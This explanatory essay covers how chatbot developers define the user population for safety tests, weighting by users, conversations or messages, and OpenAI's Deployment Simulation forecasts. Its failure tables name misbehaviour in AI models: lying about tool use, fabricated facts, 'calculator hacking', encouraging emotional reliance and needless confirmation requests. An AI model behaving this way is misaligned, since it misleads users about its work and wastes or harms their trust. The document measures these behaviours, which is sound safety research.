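# Defining the population of users against which chatbot safety tests are judged

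## What is a reference population, and why does test coverage depend on it?

In chatbot safety testing, a reference population is the set of users and conversation histories, with their proportions, against which a developer judges how much its tests cover and how often its system fails. Developers test a chatbot before release by sending it messages and grading the replies. A reply fails if, for instance, it contains sexual material that the developer forbids, or if the chatbot claims to have run a search that it never ran. To draw conclusions about the product's future users from the number of failures, the developer also needs to know who those users are, what they bring to a conversation and how common each kind of user is.

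According to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the usual test suite is a mix of prompts that testers wrote by hand, generated synthetically or picked out of real traffic because they were difficult, severe or adversarial. Hard cases are the right place to look for rare and serious faults, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends them for that purpose. But they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet a fault, because ordinary use contains few of them. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, complain that existing tests have too little coverage and are unrepresentative, complaints that make sense only relative to some population of users.

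### From the population down to the sample

Survey statisticians had terms for this long before chatbots existed. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* defines the target population as the units somebody wants information about, and acknowledges that practical limits may require a narrower "survey population". Provost (2003) distinguishes ideal, target, survey and frame populations in *Standards and Guidelines for Reporting on Coverage*, arguing that people who use survey results need to know where the gaps are.

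For a chatbot, the reference population is the target population. The sampling frame is the list or log from which the developer can draw cases, usually some part of the production telemetry, which is the company's records of real use. The developer draws an observed sample from this frame. A stratum is a group within the population, such as an age band within a country, and the developer can divide the frame and the sample into the same groups.

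Each step down can leave people out. Williams and colleagues took their ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow the company to use their data for improving models, and they excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, among other things. They describe their estimates as most representative of that filtered traffic. A frame can also include cases that do not belong in it, so the layers do not nest perfectly. Statistics Canada's list of frame errors includes omissions, duplicates, wrong inclusions and misclassified units. A person with two chatbot accounts, for example, is a duplicate.

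A larger sample is not necessarily more representative. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, describe a 1998 Dutch survey of living conditions in which a second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%. Registers showed that 15.0% of the people originally sampled had at least one parent born abroad. The share was 12.9% among those who had responded after one month and 12.5% among those who had responded after two. The second month had mostly added people from groups that were already overrepresented.

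The coverage of a set of safety tests is the share of the reference population that belongs to groups the tests reach. Survey statisticians use "coverage" differently, to mean how well a sampling frame (the list from which a sample is drawn) matches the target population. A company with complete records of all its users would have full coverage in the survey sense, even if it tested its chatbot only in English and so missed users who write in other languages.

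### The failure rate as a weighted sum

Let s stand for a stratum, p(s) for its share of the reference population, and r(s) for the rate at which the chatbot fails with the users in it. The overall failure rate is then

R = Σ p(s) · r(s),

where the sum runs over all the strata and the shares add up to 1. The formula is standard. The textbook chapter *Stratification* gives it for any proportion in a population that divides into groups. Coverage uses the same weights without the failure rates:

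C = Σ p(s), summed only over the strata that the tests reach.

Tests supply r(s). The population supplies p(s), and no amount of testing will reveal it. If R is to predict what happens after release, p(s) has to follow the deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of user, history and request occurs when the system is in use. (Whether a "case" is a user, a conversation or a single message is a choice that changes the shares.)

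Test coverage depends heavily on the weight given to each group of users. In an invented example, a chatbot's users are 45% adults who write in English, 40% other adults and 15% teenagers, and the tests cover only the English-writing adults.

| Group | Share of all users | Share if the records leave out teenagers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-writing adults | 45% | 53% | 1% |
| Other adults | 40% | 47% | 2% |
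| Teenagers | 15% | none | 5% |

Coverage is 45%. Suppose the company calculates each group's share of users from records that contain no teenagers. English-writing adults then make up 45 of every 85 recorded users, and coverage rises to 53%. The failure rate is 0.45 × 1% + 0.40 × 2% + 0.15 × 5% = 2.0% over all users, but about 1.5% over the recorded users. Leaving out teenagers, the group with the highest failure rate, makes the chatbot look both better tested and safer, even though no test result has changed.

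The testers in this example have measured only the 1% in the last column. They can establish only that English-writing adults contribute 0.45 percentage points to R and that the other 55% of users contribute between 0 and 55 points. The upper end is implausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about untested people, such as that a model which behaves well in English behaves about as well in Portuguese, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

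The coverage figure has two weaknesses that follow from its definition. It depends on what counts as "reaching" a group, so a tester who adds one prompt in Spanish could claim to have reached the other adults and report 85%. It also treats r(s) as known for every group the tests reach, although r(s) is itself an average over everyone in the group. A hundred adversarial prompts in English yield r(s) for English-writing adults only if those adults mostly send adversarial prompts. The question of weights therefore also arises within each stratum, and Williams and colleagues accordingly describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

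### The operational profile

Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier. John Musa, a specialist in software reliability, described the "operational profile" in a 1993 article in *IEEE Software*. StickyMinds' *More reliable software faster and cheaper* defines an operation as a major logical task of the system, and an operational profile as the complete set of operations with their probabilities of occurrence. In training slides, Musa (1999) illustrated the idea with a telephone product called Fone Follower. Handling an answered voice call for a subscriber with no pager had a probability of 0.18, the same call unanswered 0.17, and a fax call 0.15. Together, these three operations made up half of all use.

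With a profile in hand, engineers run each operation about as often as customers will and track how often the software fails. This gives an estimate of how reliable the software will be for customers. A plain count of bugs can't provide that, since a bug in a function that nobody uses causes no failures. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) call this a much better measure of the likely user experience than the alternatives, but subject to the accuracy of the profile. That caveat is the main lesson of Musa's work for chatbot testing, because a reliability estimate depends on the profile as well as the test results, and engineers can get the profile wrong even if they run every test perfectly.

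The analogy between Fone Follower and a chatbot is imperfect. Fone Follower's designers had a finite list of operations, but chatbot users can type anything, so someone has to invent categories before anyone can estimate their shares. Different categories will give different coverage figures from the same tests. Frequency is also an incomplete guide to importance. Musa's slides mention cutting the number of little-used operations as one application of a profile. That is sensible for a telephone service but risky for a chatbot, where a rare kind of conversation may end in someone's death. The RIT slides direct effort to the most critical operations as well as the most frequent ones, and safety testers have even more reason to do so.

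### What "representative" can mean

A developer can avoid all this by calling its test cases representative, but that word has several meanings. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers in 1979 and 1980 on its use in everyday writing, science, statistics and the history of statistics. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, count six usages in the first two papers. "Representative" can be praise for the data with no supporting argument. It can mean that no selective force determined who was included, that the sample is a miniature of the population, or that it consists of typical or ideal cases. It can also mean coverage, where every part of the population appears at least once. In scientific writing, it can be a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer specifies later. Schouten and colleagues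 put the total at nine.

Some dataset makers still call their data representative without adequate support. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found a 2021 dataset whose documentation called it representative of all possible time-sensitive information because its makers had sampled it from long Wikipedia passages.

For chatbot tests, the most important conflict is between the miniature and coverage. In the invented example, a miniature of 1,000 cases would contain 150 teenagers, and its raw failure rate would estimate R directly. It would provide little information about small groups, since a group that makes up one user in a thousand would supply only one case. A suite built for coverage might instead take 300 cases from each of the three groups. That gives a decent estimate of r(s) for every group, but teenagers now make up a third of the cases, so the plain average of the results is 2.7%, while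 the true R is 2.0%. Both samples are "representative" in senses that Kruskal and Mosteller documented. Testers need p(s) in either case, to build the miniature or to calculate R from the coverage suite's results.

The history of sampling offers a partial solution. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the idea of a sample as a miniature of the population to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer. He proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895 and met the objection that calculation cannot replace the observation of facts. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. On his account, a method can be representative even if the sample is quite out of proportion to the population, so long as every unit's chance of selection is known and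 can serve as a weight. This works well for a company that samples at random from its own logs, but only for the users recorded there. A user who left no record had no chance of selection, so weighting the sample cannot account for that user.

Chasalow and Levy also explain that a sample cannot match its population in every respect, because there are too many variables to check and a full match would have to hold for every combination of them. Researchers therefore have to prioritize some variables, and the right choice depends on the sample's purpose. Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018) note that the same survey can be representative for one researcher's variables and misleading for another's. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), answering a reader on his blog, doubted that any formal definition exists and said that representativeness depends on how the sample will be used. A survey sampler replied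 in the comments that the term should be dropped, since everything people mean by it already has an exact name, such as "stratified sample with proportionate allocation". Gelman defended it as an ideal that samples can approach but never reach.

A safety claim is more useful in practice if it lists the strata (the groups into which users are divided), their shares, and the date and source of the records than if it only says the test is "representative of our users." That phrase doesn't commit a company to anything, while a list gives outsiders specific details they can dispute.

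### Users with histories

Musa's profile assigned probabilities to operations. For a personalised chatbot, the equivalent is a distribution over prompts together with users' histories, because the reply depends on both. A user's history includes the conversation so far, any saved memories and the user's settings. For example, if someone with a blank account asks how to get by on 800 calories a day, the chatbot may give general advice with a warning. If the same person wrote last week about being treated for anorexia, and the system carries that into the conversation, the reply may be quite different. The standard for judging it also changes, since advice that is tolerable for a stranger may be a serious failure for this user. A test that sends the request without any history covers only one of many possible cases, and it may not be a common one.

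The population therefore consists of users with their histories, and each stratum has to be defined by both. Including histories can reduce coverage sharply. Suppose, in the invented example, that 60% of the English-writing adults have saved memories that affect their replies, and that the testers used only blank accounts. The tests then cover only the other 40% of that group, and coverage drops from 45% to 18%.

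Strata also multiply. Three groups of users, with and without saved memories, at the start of a conversation or well into it, make twelve strata, and ten topics of conversation make 120. The developer needs the share of each combination and can't calculate it just from how many users are teenagers and how many have memory switched on. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report a similar difficulty with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers who tried to balance the people in it by demographic traits could do so for only one trait at a time, because combining traits such as race and gender left too few pictures in each group.

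Williams and colleagues address part of the problem by testing on conversation prefixes, which are real conversations cut off after a user message so that the new model can write the next reply. The prefixes preserve what users and the chatbot had already said, in the same proportions as the sampled traffic, so nobody has to list the possible histories in advance. However, this makes the population depend partly on the system being tested. The earlier replies in each prefix came from an older model, and people who talk to the new one for a few months will build up different histories.

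## Which people should count, and how much weight should each have?

To define the shares p(s) in the weighted sum, a developer must decide whom to include in the reference population and whether to count users, conversations or messages. The second choice determines how much weight each person gets. The developer must make both choices before looking at any data, because usage records can't settle them.

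### Current, intended and foreseeable users

The chatbot's current users are the easiest population to defend, because the company has records of them and can check a forecast about them against what happens after release. They are probably at least as good as any other population for predicting next month's failures.

A chatbot's current behaviour partly determines who uses it. In Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. Anthropic attributes this to Claude's training, which discourages such conversations. If the company relaxed that training, people who wanted roleplay would presumably start using Claude, and a test suite weighted by earlier traffic would contain almost nothing about them. Counting only current users also leaves out people who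 gave up on a chatbot because it failed them.

A developer can instead count the people for whom it built the product. This may be the only population available for a new product, which has no current users, and it commits the company in advance to a description that outsiders can check. But the company writes that description. If the terms of service in the earlier invented example admitted only adults, the company could exclude the teenagers by definition, even though they would still be using the chatbot. Its overall failure rate would then drop from 2.0% to 1.5%, just as it did when they were missing from the records. People may also use a chatbot in ways the company did not intend. Anthropic did not design Claude for emotional support, but 2.9% of the conversations it studied were "affective", meaning people came for personal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or roleplay.

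Terms of service do not keep people out. Children give false ages, people in crisis ask for things the rules forbid, and some users try to break the safeguards. A company can foresee all of this, and a failure harms these people, perhaps more than anyone else, whether or not they were allowed to use the chatbot. Deciding how much weight to give them is difficult. A company can be sure that some children use its chatbot without knowing whether they make up 2% of users or 15%, particularly if its records leave them out. In the invented example, that uncertainty puts the overall rate anywhere between about 1.6% and 2.0%. Foreseeability also doesn't clearly limit whom to include, because almost any kind of person is foreseeable among hundreds of millions of users, and a developer has to stop listing them somewhere.

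The widest population includes people who never use the chatbot, such as a woman whose former partner asks it to help track her movements. She bears the harm without having chosen the risk, which is a strong reason to count her. But she sends no messages, so she has no share of the traffic for a developer to sample. It makes more sense to account for her in r(s) than in p(s). The case is her former partner's conversation, and a helpful reply counts as a failure because it endangers her, even if it pleases him.

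A company can use its current users if it only wants to forecast its failure rate, but if it tells the public its chatbot is safe, it needs to count foreseeable users too, since the public includes them. One report can give a headline rate for current users and separate failure rates for foreseeable groups whose share nobody can measure. If the rates were pooled into a single figure, it would depend on a guess about those groups' share that readers couldn't see.

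### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act defines "intended" and "foreseeable" in law, although it applies them to uses of an AI system and not directly to users. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Because advertising counts, a company cannot easily promote a chatbot to everyone and then claim it was meant only for office workers. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A 15-year-old's use of a chatbot offered only to adults would plausibly qualify.

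Definitions alone create no duties. The main duties to consider particular people are in Articles 9 and 10, which do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both articles because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below come from that regulation.

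| Provision | Systems it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3, definitions | All AI systems | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5, new ban on certain sexual material | Any AI system that generates or manipulates it | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 9 and 10, listed uses (Annex III) | High-risk systems only | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9 and 10, regulated products (Annex I) | High-risk systems only | 2 August 2028 |

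A system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy, or if it belongs to certain regulated products, including some medical devices. A chatbot for everyday conversation is not high-risk merely because vulnerable people talk to it. A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly.

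The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must also consider whether the system, in view of its intended purpose, is likely to adversely affect people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. It does not require them to test the system with a sample of teenagers, and because the duty depends on the system's intended purpose, providers have some control over how far it extends.

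The European Commission's *Article 10* requires test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Providers must also take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting, and identify gaps in the data that prevent them from complying. The people the data must represent may not be the system's users. When a bank scores loan applications with an AI system, the bank's staff are the users, but the data must represent the applicants. The article sets no number for "sufficiently", so a provider still has to choose which characteristics should match and how closely.

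The newest provision covers ordinary chatbots if they can make images. The Digital Omnibus adds a ban to Article 5 that applies from 2 December 2026. Providers may not market a system that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose. They also may not market a system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and they lack adequate safeguards, taking foreseeable misuse into account. A provider therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its terms forbid such requests. It has to count users who break those terms, in order to protect people who may never have used the system.

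General-purpose models, which underlie most chatbots, have separate rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a safety chapter for models that pose "systemic risk". The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to help show that they comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signatories treat the number of end users, including people who reach the model through another company's product, as a possible source of risk. Their evaluations must have external validity, meaning that the results should hold outside the test, and must match the expected context of use. The code's examples of context are software and tools, not kinds of people. Vulnerable groups appear in a list of optional research methods, under interviews, surveys and community consultations.

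Signatories must also describe to the EU's AI Office how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it, along with its uncertainties and assumptions. A company could include a full reference population in that description, but none of these provisions requires it to do so or to give each group of users a particular share of the tests.

Medical device law is more demanding on this point. Under EU Regulation 2017/745, a manufacturer's technical documentation must specify the intended patient population, the medical conditions and any contraindications. American regulators also expect a device's indications for use to describe the patients. A company that sold a chatbot as a treatment for depression would have to specify, for example, adults with mild or moderate symptoms. Regulators could then ask whether its clinical evidence came from such adults. The approach works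 best when a doctor controls access to the product and can turn away people for whom it hasn't been tested. People can sign up for a general chatbot without that screening, which is a good reason to count its foreseeable users as well as its intended ones.

### Users, conversations and messages

A company that samples at random from its message log selects users in proportion to how many messages they send. In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 users. In one week, 90 light users send 10 messages each, and the chatbot fails on 1 in 10,000 of their messages. The other 10 users send 500 messages each, and the chatbot fails on 5 in 10,000 of theirs.

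The 90 light users send 900 messages during the week and can expect 0.09 failures between them, while the 10 heavy users send 5,000 and can expect 2.5. If every message counts equally, the rate is 2.59 failures in 5,900 messages, or 4.4 per 10,000. Weighting each group's rate by its share of users instead gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 per 10,000. A company could also estimate the share of users who meet at least one failure during the week. If failures are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^10, or 0.1%, for a light user and 1 − 0.9995^500, or 22%, for a heavy one, which averages to about 2.3% over all 100 users.

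In general, let user i send nᵢ messages, let fᵢ be the share of them on which the chatbot fails, and let N be the number of users. Then:

Rate per message = Σ nᵢfᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Rate with users counted equally = (1/N) Σ fᵢ

Share of users who meet a failure = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − fᵢ)^nᵢ]

The rate per message equals the rate with users counted equally plus the covariance of nᵢ and fᵢ divided by the average number of messages per user. In the example, the difference between the two rates is 176.4 / 59, or 3.0 per 10,000. If heavy and light users had the same failure rate, the two rates would be equal no matter how much their use differed.

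A difference is plausible for chatbots because heavy users may have longer conversations, which can be harder to handle safely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a separate test of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which a newer model was safer and its safety held up better as the conversation went on.

Counting by conversation usually gives a result in between, but the result depends on how people divide their messages into conversations. If the light users' conversations have 2 messages each and the heavy users' have 50, there are 450 light conversations and 100 heavy ones.

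| What counts equally | Weight of the 90 light users | Weight of the 10 heavy users | Failures per 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user | 90% | 10% | 1.4 |
| Each conversation | 82% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Each message | 15% | 85% | 4.4 |

If the heavy users instead started a new conversation after every two messages, counting by conversation would give 4.4 again. A redesign that encouraged people to start new conversations could therefore change the measured rate even if the chatbot failed as often as before.

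The 2.3% also assumes that failures are independent. In practice they probably cluster, since a saved memory that misleads the chatbot once may mislead it again. If failures came in clusters of five, the expected number would still be 2.59, but only about 0.5% of users would experience one.

These figures are all correct. The rate per message helps predict the total number of failures and is the natural choice if each failure does about the same harm. The share of users who meet a failure is more useful when a single bad reply could be fatal, because a second failure with the same person adds less harm than a first failure with someone else. A safety threshold needs to specify which one it uses. Article 9 will require providers of high-risk systems to test against "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand, but it does not specify the unit. With a limit of 2 failures per 10,000,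 the invented chatbot would pass if users counted equally and fail if messages did.

Social media companies have faced a similar choice between counting posts and counting views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, measures the share of views that go to posts that violate its rules. This weights each post by its number of views, so a post that nobody sees has no weight. Pinterest chose this measure because it reflects what users experienced. It has the same limitation as a rate per message, since a thousand views of violating posts could be a thousand people seeing one each or one person seeing a thousand.

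Pinterest's method also suggests how to estimate a rate across users from a sample of posts or messages. The company samples some posts more heavily than others, records each one's chance of selection and divides by that chance when calculating the result. A chatbot company that samples messages can similarly weight each one by 1/nᵢ, so that a heavy user's message counts 1/500 and a light user's 1/10. The result estimates the rate with users counted equally. But the company must know how many messages each sampled user sent, and the sample may contain little data on most of its users. Of 1,000 messages sampled from the invented chatbot, only about 150 would come from the light users who make up 90% of the population.

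### How much the unit matters in ChatGPT's traffic

In October 2025, OpenAI published per-user and per-message estimates of how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of serious mental distress.

| Signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

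The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages. The two figures for suicide are not quite comparable, because the one for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The ratios are also imprecise because the shares are rounded. For psychosis, the unrounded share of users could be anywhere from 4 to 15 times the share of messages.

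Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. On that figure, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 1.2 million showed signs of heightened attachment. OpenAI warns that these categories overlap, so the three numbers cannot be added to get a total.

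The gap between the published percentages of users and messages could arise in more than one way. Suppose that users with signs of psychosis send k times as many messages as the average user, and that a share q of their messages contains such signs. Then the share of messages equals the share of users multiplied by k and q, so kq is 0.01/0.07, or about one seventh. If these users write an average amount, one in seven of their messages contains signs. If they write five times as much, one in 35 does. A developer building tests would want to know which case is true, because in the second case most of the relevant messages look ordinary on their own and the danger is in the user's message history.

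The unit also affects how many relevant cases a sample contains. At OpenAI's rates, 100,000 random messages would include about 10 with signs of psychosis or mania, while 100,000 random weekly users would include about 70 people with such signs. Even 70 is a small number for estimating a failure rate, which is one reason developers also write tests for rare situations. For example, OpenAI scored its updated model at 92% compliance with the desired behaviour on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. But multiplying the remaining 8% by the 0.07% of weekly users who show signs of psychosis or mania would not give the share of users who get a bad reply, because OpenAI selected conversations that were likely to cause failures and says their error rates do not represent average traffic.

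All of these estimates are sensitive to misclassification. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis, a classifier that caught them all but also wrongly flagged 1 harmless message in 10,000 would produce an estimate of about 0.02%, twice the true share. Counting by user can increase the error. If one flagged message were enough to count a user, someone who sent 100 harmless messages a week would have about a 1% chance of being wrongly counted, far above the 0.07% that OpenAI reports. A developer can correct for known error rates with a standard formula given by Dobi and colleagues, in which the corrected share is (m − f)/(r − f), where m is the measured share, f the rate of false positives and r the share of true cases that the classifier catches. When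 the true share is this small, however, a slight error in f can make the corrected share far too high or too low.

Many published statistics about chatbot use count only messages. OpenAI Signals, a public set of statistics about ChatGPT, uses a sample of 100,000 consumer messages a month from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18 and leaves out enterprise accounts. Because the logging system behind the sample changed over time, OpenAI weights the messages so that each day has its true share of the month's total. The weights never exceed 1.5, and they don't correct for some users sending more messages than others. A table in the release gives each age group's share of messages, which is easy to misread as its share of users. If people aged 18 to 24 each sent twice as many messages as other users, they could send a third of the messages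 but make up a fifth of the users.

### The time window

The share of users who meet a failure also depends on the period measured. In the invented example, 2.3% of users met a failure in a week. If the same people kept writing at the same pace and failures stayed independent, 6.7% would meet one within four weeks and about 15% within a year. The failure rate would remain 4.4 per 10,000 messages. A company can make its reported share of users look small by choosing a short period, and an outsider can't compare two such figures without knowing the period for each.

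The time window also affects who is in the population. A person who opens the chatbot twice a year would be in a yearly count but missing from most weekly ones. Counting by week gives more weight to regular users, much as counting by message gives more weight to heavy users. Weekly counts may leave out important cases, since some people may turn to a chatbot only in a crisis.

A weekly figure cannbe converted into a yearly one without more information. Suppose ChatGPT had the same users every week and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning in any given week. The yearly share would be 0.15% if they were always the same people, but 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, if no one showed signs in more than one week. These possibilities call for different tests. A few people in lasting distress would have long histories that the chatbot ought to take into account, while many people in brief distress might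 have histories about homework and recipes. The company has to follow users from week to week to find out which possibility is closer to the truth.

### Counting histories

For a personalised chatbot, the most important unit to count is a user with a history, and a large sample of conversations is not enough to do this. A company has to link each user's conversations, which is impossible when people use the chatbot without an account and misleading when a family shares one. It also needs the user's saved memories and settings as they were when each message arrived, because a memory saved in June should not affect a test that replays a conversation from March. If the user has deleted some conversations, the company may have a saved memory without the exchange that produced it.

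The effort is worthwhile because some dangers are visible only across a user's history. OpenAI says that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, and that the signals can be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. Its work on the problem covers self-harm and harm to others. A user whose risk becomes clear only over time would look like everyone else in a random sample of single messages.

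Anthropic's study of emotional use shows the limits of sampling conversations. The company randomly sampled about 4.5 million conversations from 13 days in April 2025 and identified 131,484 of them as affective. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that no affective category averaged more than 1.15 sampled conversations per user. Anthropic concludes that a small number of "power users" did not drive its results, but cautions that such users may still exist.

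The average of 1.15 conversations per user is weak evidence of how often people came back, because a sparse sample produces a low average almost regardless of their behaviour. Suppose every user had 30 affective conversations in those 13 days and the company sampled 1 conversation in 100. (Anthropic's actual sampling rate may have been quite different.) About 26% of users would appear in the sample, with an average of 1.15 conversations each. If the company sampled more densely, people who rarely came back could produce the same average. A low average does show that no single person dominates the sample, but heavy users as a group could still supply most of it, just as they supply 85% of the messages in the invented example.

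Researchers with such a sample cannot tell whether someone returned every night, relied on the chatbot more each week or had stopped seeing friends. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no data following people over time and did no analysis by user, which made emotional dependency difficult to study. It compared the first three and last three messages of affective conversations with at least six messages, excluding roleplay, and found that people's language tended to become slightly more positive. But someone whose mood improves slightly during every conversation could still start each one sadder than the last, which only a record of that person's successive conversations would reveal.

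A company that wants to count histories can sample users and then collect everything each of them did within a chosen window. For the same number of conversations, this covers far fewer people, so estimates for the whole population are less precise. The company must also assemble detailed records of individual lives, which is much more intrusive than reading scattered messages. A reasonable compromise is to use a large sample of conversations to estimate overall shares and a smaller sample of users to study histories, stating the window and unit for each.

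## How is the population built from production records?

Once a developer has decided whom to count, it has to turn its usage records into test cases. Williams and colleagues call their method for this Deployment Simulation. They replay real ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased OpenAI model, grade its replies, and use the share that fail to forecast the failure rate after release. They published their forecasts alongside the rates OpenAI later measured, so outsiders can judge how well a population built this way predicts real use.

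### From the log to a forecast

The method starts with a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Suppose the sample includes the seventh message in a conversation about a failing marriage. The conversation up to that point becomes the prefix, and the candidate model writes its own reply to the seventh message in an environment that resembles the real product.

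An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important ones, write a grading prompt for each category and freeze those prompts. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the final reply in each conversation. After release, the researchers apply the same prompts to the new model's real replies and compare the rates of misbehaviour in the two sets.

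The uniform sample gives the shares p(s) directly and counts every message equally. This weighting suits a forecast of failures per 100,000 replies, the unit Williams and colleagues use, but not an estimate of how many people encounter a failure. OpenAI also removes account identifiers before the analysis, so the researchers presumably cannot tell whether 30 failures happened to 30 people or to three.

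The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after the researchers excluded some, such as those from business accounts. About 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content or advice that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

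Four releases allow three forecasts, since each forecast needs traffic from an earlier model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

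### What the forecasts got right

The researchers compared their method, Deployment Simulation, with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Nine categories appear in both, which makes 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of them, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 cases and in 20 of all 27, compared with 7 and 16 for Challenging Prompts.

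Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. It is fair to count these misses, because a test that no model fails can't show differences between models, but a developer could fix them by finding harder extremism prompts. Without that category, the lead over Challenging Prompts shrinks to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

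Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs (20 categories in three releases). This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates run from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, and a forecaster who knows only which failures are common and which are rare will get a high correlation. Forecasts that were all exactly half the true rate would have a correlation of 1.

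The multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller, is more informative. OpenAI reports a median of 1.5×, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, however, reusing the rates measured for GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about 1.5×.

### What they got wrong

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a baseline that assumes nothing changes. The evidence did not support it (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures OpenAI later observed. The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Common failures dominate this score, and the average depends heavily on a few of them. Excluding "fabricated facts", where the simulation did badly, would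 have put it ahead, while excluding "lying about tools", where it did very well, would have made it lose by much more.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
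| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(All rates are per 100,000 replies.)

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the categories that mattered more, those whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. It beat the no-change assumption in 8 of those 11 categories, and in only 3 of the other 9. But selecting categories this way favors the simulation, because the no-change assumption must be wrong by at least 1.5× in every one of them. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

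A developer is more likely to ask whether a large forecast change will come true. GPT-5.4's forecast rate differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories. The real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of these and in the opposite direction in the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking). Some of this error comes from comparing a simulated rate with a real one. If the simulation undercounts a failure by half for every model, comparing two simulations still gives the right direction. The researchers got their 12 out of 13 by comparing simulations in this way.

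The advantage over Challenging Prompts is also uncertain. The researchers converted the Challenging Prompts results into forecast rates by fitting a line through the results for three earlier models in each category. Deployment Simulation came closer than these forecasts in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. However, the researchers had corrected a mistake in the fitted rates after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmatory. With the forecasts they registered before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

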